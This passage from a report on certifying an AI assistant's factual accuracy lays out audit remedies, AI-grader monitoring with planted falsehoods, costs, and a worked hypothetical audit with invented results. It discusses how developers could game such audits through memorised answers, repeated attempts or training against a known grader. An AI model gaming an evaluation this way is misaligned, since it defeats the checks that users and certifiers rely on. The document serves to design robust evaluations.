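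The random human check of unflagged claims can catch falsehoods that only the AI grader misses. To find those that ordinary fact-checkers also miss, the certifier needs specialists with more time and different sources. This is expensive, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of accepted claims are false would require the specialists to check 998 of them and find no errors.

### Comparing the remedies

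The remedies address different problems, so a certifier needs more than one:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random queries for each audit | Privacy clearance and fact-checking every time | Removes the benefit of memorized answers and lucky rehearsals | Repeated official attempts; training against the grader |
| Secret set, used once | Writing questions and running the assistant securely | Prevents leaks before the test | Ordinary use, unless the questions come from it; training against the grader |
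| Limit on attempts | A developer with an improved assistant may have to wait | Reduces the chance of a lucky pass | Leaks; training against the grader |
| Error budget across attempts | Larger samples | Caps the chance that a developer ever passes by luck | Leaks; training against the grader |
| Delayed or pass-or-fail feedback | Developers find it harder to fix errors | Makes it harder to adapt to the test | Leaks from other sources; blind spots the developer already knows |
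| Rotated graders | Calibrating each new grader | Makes it harder to exploit one grader's weaknesses | Mistakes that the graders share |
| Checks after release | More fact-checking, after errors have reached users | Tests the assistant on queries nobody could have prepared for | Falsehoods that the new checkers also accept |

Fresh queries give the most benefit for the extra work, because the certifier has to check new answers anyway. An error budget also adds fairly little work. The certifier could allow a 2.5% risk on a developer's first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after that. The total risk can never exceed 5%, however many attempts the developer makes. Under the zero-error plan for the 1% limit, the first attempt needs 368 claims and each later one needs about 69 more than the last. The drawback is that even a developer that has really improved its assistant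 needs the larger samples on later attempts.

Feedback involves a similar trade-off, because a developer that learns only that it failed can't tell what to fix. A certifier that draws new queries for each audit can publish the errors afterward and retire the queries. It should still keep some grading details secret, including which AI grader it will use next and which claims the specialists will recheck.

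Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every result, including those of private versions, and suggest a limit of three versions per developer at a time. The hypothetical certifier is stricter and allows each developer only two official attempts a year. It freezes the configuration before drawing fresh queries and publishes both results, counting a withdrawal as a fail. It accepts a 5% risk of an undeserved pass on each attempt, so a developer whose assistants are exactly at a limit has almost a 10% chance of getting one each year. It also changes its AI grader between audits and has specialists recheck a random sample of accepted claims during the audit and after release.

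## A complete audit worked through with numbers

In this example, the certifier tests the hypothetical assistant against both standards. All the results are invented, but the prices come from published studies.

### Planning the claim standard

If claims were independent, the certifier would need 1,941 of them and could allow 12 errors. With a design effect of 2.4, the certifier instead needs 583 whole answers, containing about 4,664 claims, and can allow up to 28 errors. The certifier divides these answers among the domains in proportion to traffic, then draws extra answers from the two smaller domains.

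| Domain | Share of claims | Core answers | Extra answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 525 | 0 | 525 |
| Professional advice | 8% | 46 | 154 | 200 |
| Current events | 2% | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| All | 100% | 583 | 342 | 925 |

Only the core answers count towards the 1% limit. Two people judge each of the 7,400 claims, which makes 14,800 verdicts, and senior checkers settle the claims on which the two disagree, about 2% of the total.

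The plan also has to allow for claims that checkers can't settle. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), people checked 1,913 claims from language models' answers about rumours on Japanese social media. They couldn't settle 29% of the claims using at most ten preselected web pages for each. The share can be much lower with open search and easier subjects. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon used Google Search to check 5,477 claims that AI models had made while explaining their judgments of academic reviews, and found too little evidence to settle 61 of them (1.1%).

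If even 1.1% of the 4,664 core claims, or 52 claims, remained unresolved, the assistant would fail without a single proven error, because unresolved claims count as false. The certifier therefore budgets for a second, longer search on every unresolved claim.

### Planning the severe standard

An assistant can pass the severe standard with about 30,000 answers, but only if none contains a severe falsehood. If its true rate of severe falsehoods is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of passing. To raise that chance to about 80%, the certifier needs roughly 194,400 answers and can allow up to 12 failures.

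People can't read that many answers, so an AI grader reads them first. People then check every answer it flags, because most flags will be false alarms.

To bound how many falsehoods the grader misses, people also have to read some of the answers it doesn't flag. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a minimum for how many they must read, however they choose them. Suppose the certifier reserves 30% of the allowed falsehood rate of 1 in 10,000 for missed falsehoods, and wants the audit to have at least an 80% chance of success if the grader misses nothing. By the paper's theorem, people must then read at least 25,000 unflagged answers on average. The simple zero-error plan requires almost 100,000.

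The certifier can avoid most of this reading by planting falsehoods and measuring how many the grader catches, but the result then depends on an assumption. The table compares the options for an assistant whose falsehood rate is half the limit and a grader that catches 95% of severe falsehoods.

| Design | Answers the grader reads | Answers people read | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 194,400 | 82% |
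| Grader, with misses bounded by reading unflagged answers | 1,250,000 | about 112,000 | 73% |
| Grader, with misses bounded by planted falsehoods | 220,000 | about 5,200 | 71% |

The certifier chooses the last design. It plants 300 severe falsehoods in real answers, and the grader may miss at most 21. A grader that catches less than 90% has under a 5% chance of passing this test. The certifier then assumes a catch rate of 90%, which raises the required sample from 194,400 answers to about 216,000, rounded up to 220,000. The audit still allows up to 12 severe falsehoods. The overall risk of a wrongful pass stays within 5%, because a poor grader would probably fail the planted test and a good one would probably find more than 12 severe falsehoods in a bad assistant's answers.

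A 90% catch rate is hard to reach. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports that two specially trained checkers caught 91% and 93% of texts with hallucinations, while the best model without this training caught 60%. A grader that catches 92% would pass the planted test only about 30% of the time.

The plan also assumes that the grader catches the assistant's own falsehoods at least as often as planted ones. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted 11 types of error into answers to medical questions and found that an AI fact-checker told the altered answers from the originals better for some types than for others. The certifier should therefore plant many types of error and report the catch rate for each.

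As a partial check on this assumption, people also read 3,000 random unflagged answers. Finding no severe falsehood would only show that the grader misses one in fewer than about 10 in 10,000 answers, so this check can detect a very bad grader but may not detect a mediocre one.

### What the audit costs

Niwa and colleagues paid $14,632 for three verdicts on each of 1,952 claims, or $2.50 and three minutes per verdict. Specialists cost more, and *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) lists medical experts at $130 an hour. An AI grader costs much less. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, reports a cost of $28.70 for 30,780 AI judgments, or about a tenth of a cent each.

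| Work | Quantity | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on claims | 14,800 | $2.50 each | $37,000 |
| Disputed and unresolved claims | 230 | Half an hour of a specialist's time | $15,000 |
| Flagged claims, one per flagged answer | 2,200 | Ten minutes of a specialist's time | $47,700 |
| Unflagged answers | 3,000 | $2.50 each | $7,500 |
| Planted falsehoods | 300 | Ten minutes of a specialist's time | $6,500 |
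| Grader's verdicts on claims | 1,760,000 | $0.00093 each | $1,600 |

The total is about $115,000, including about $63,000 for the severe standard (the last four rows). If people had read all 194,400 answers at $2.50 each, that standard alone would have cost $486,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving at Pinterest, where AI labelling made it more than ten times cheaper to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

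The estimate is probably low. Niwa and colleagues' checkers didn't have to search for evidence, and the grader in *JHealthBench-L* compared answers with written criteria, which is cheaper than searching the web. If each ordinary verdict and each unflagged answer took 15 minutes, the total would be about $204,000 at $30 an hour, the rate *Beyond Majority Vote* gives for skill-tested checkers. Checking the flagged claims would cost between $25,000 and $73,000, depending on whether physicians earned about $68 an hour, as in *JHealthBench-L*, or the $200 that *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) paid American physicians. None of these figures includes the certifier's own staff or secure access to the developer's logs.

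### Results for the claim standard

The first round of checking finds 16 false claims in the core sample and leaves 52 unresolved. The second search shows that 45 of the 52 are true and 2 are false. That leaves 18 false claims and 5 unresolved. Unresolved claims count as false, so the total is 23 and the assistant passes.

| Sample | Claims | Counted as false | Rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
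| Core sample | 4,664 | 23 | 0.49% | 0.85% |
| Everyday questions | 4,200 | 12 | 0.29% | 0.60% |
| Professional advice | 1,600 | 30 | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Current events | 1,600 | 77 | 4.8% | 6.4% |

The last two rows include the extra answers. All the bounds use the planned design effect of 2.4. The 23 errors came from 17 answers; 12 had one error, four had two and one had three. This gives a measured design effect of about 1.6, below the planned 2.4, so the certifier doesn't have to lower the number of errors allowed. Of the core answers, 2.9% had at least one error.

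### Results for the severe standard

The grader misses 12 of the 300 planted falsehoods, which is within the limit. It flags 2,200 of the 220,000 answers. Specialists find that 61 of the flagged claims are false. They can't determine whether one other flagged claim is true, and it would be dangerous if false. They find no severe falsehood in the 3,000 unflagged answers they check.

Three specialists then rate the severity of each false claim. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from AI, a recommendation counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. That rule favours the assistant, so this certifier decided in advance that two out of three would be enough. The choice turns out to matter:

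| Specialists who must agree | Severe falsehoods, including the unresolved one | Upper bound per 10,000 answers | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Two of three (the plan) | 14 | 1.11 | No |
| Any one | 19 | 1.41 | No |

The 14 counted cases in 220,000 answers give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 0.99 in 10,000. Dividing by the assumed catch rate of 90% raises the bound to 1.11, so it exceeds the limit only because the grader may have missed some falsehoods. Without the assumption about planted falsehoods, the certifier would have to rely on the 3,000 unflagged answers, and the bound would be about 13 in 10,000.

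The assistant hasn't met the severe standard, but the audit hasn't shown that its falsehood rate exceeds the limit either. A lower bound calculated in the same way, but assuming that the grader missed nothing, is 0.38 in 10,000, which is below the limit. The developer bears the burden of proof, so an undecided result means the assistant doesn't get the certificate.

The certifier can't add more answers now because the plan didn't provide for an extension. The next audit could use a sequential method from the start. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes one candidate, which combines AI verdicts with human checks chosen as the audit proceeds.

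If the assistant's true rate is close to the 0.7 in 10,000 estimated here, it would need a new audit of roughly 750,000 answers to have an 80% chance of passing. The developer may do better to look for a common cause, because rare failures can be highly concentrated. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), about 82% of one model's failures on a type of mathematics problem occurred when one number in the question had a particular value. If several of the 14 cases came from the same outdated dosing page, blocking that page might bring the rate well below the limit, although the changed assistant would need a new audit.

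### What the bounds leave out

The 95% confidence covers only some of the ways in which the audit could be wrong:

| Source of uncertainty | Covered by the bounds? |
|---|---|
| Chance in which answers were drawn | Yes |
| Errors that cluster within answers | Yes, if the true design effect is no more than 2.4; it doesn't affect the severe standard |
| Grader's false alarms | Yes, because specialists check every flag |
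| Grader's misses | Only if it catches real falsehoods at least 90% of the time, as the planted test suggests |
| Unresolved claims | Yes, because they count as false |
| False claims that people accept as true | No |
| Judgments of severity | No |
| Difference between the sample and real use | No |

The certifier can still calculate how large some of the errors the bound doesn't cover would have to be to change the result. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if checkers recognize at least a known share of the cases they look for, dividing the bound by that share keeps it valid. With a bound of 0.85%, the assistant still passes the claim standard if the fact-checkers recognize at least 85% of false claims. If users who opted out of data sharing send 20% of the messages, the rate for all users stays below 1% only if fewer than 1.6% of claims made to those who opted out are false.

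### What the certificate could say

The developer applied for a certificate covering both standards and doesn't get it. If the certifier's rules allow a limited certificate for the claim standard, it could truthfully read:

> The certifier checked 4,664 factual claims in 583 randomly selected answers that this assistant, in the configuration listed below, gave to consumers in English between 2 and 29 November 2026. The certifier concludes with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the assistant's checkable claims were false. This conclusion counts unresolved claims as false and assumes that the fact-checkers recognize at least 85% of false claims. The measured rate for current events was higher, at about 5%. The audit did not show that severe falsehoods occur in fewer than 1 answer in 10,000, so users should independently check any answer that could cause serious harm if it were wrong. This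 certificate does not cover business customers, users who opted out of data sharing (20% of consumer messages) or any other configuration. It expires on 31 May 2027.

The auditors shouldn't describe the assistant as "99% accurate" on the certificate, because they counted false claims and not missing or unhelpful answers. They also shouldn't call severe falsehoods "rare", since readers could conclude that the assistant met the severe standard.

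The developer can check a draft for factual mistakes. The AI Assurance Lab, which evaluates medical AI, lets applicants correct details such as the version and configuration, but doesn't let them change the evaluation criteria or the conclusions. A certifier also needs wording for an audit it couldn't complete. DSSG's report template has a separate rating for this, "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which would apply if the developer had refused to let the certifier draw answers from its logs.
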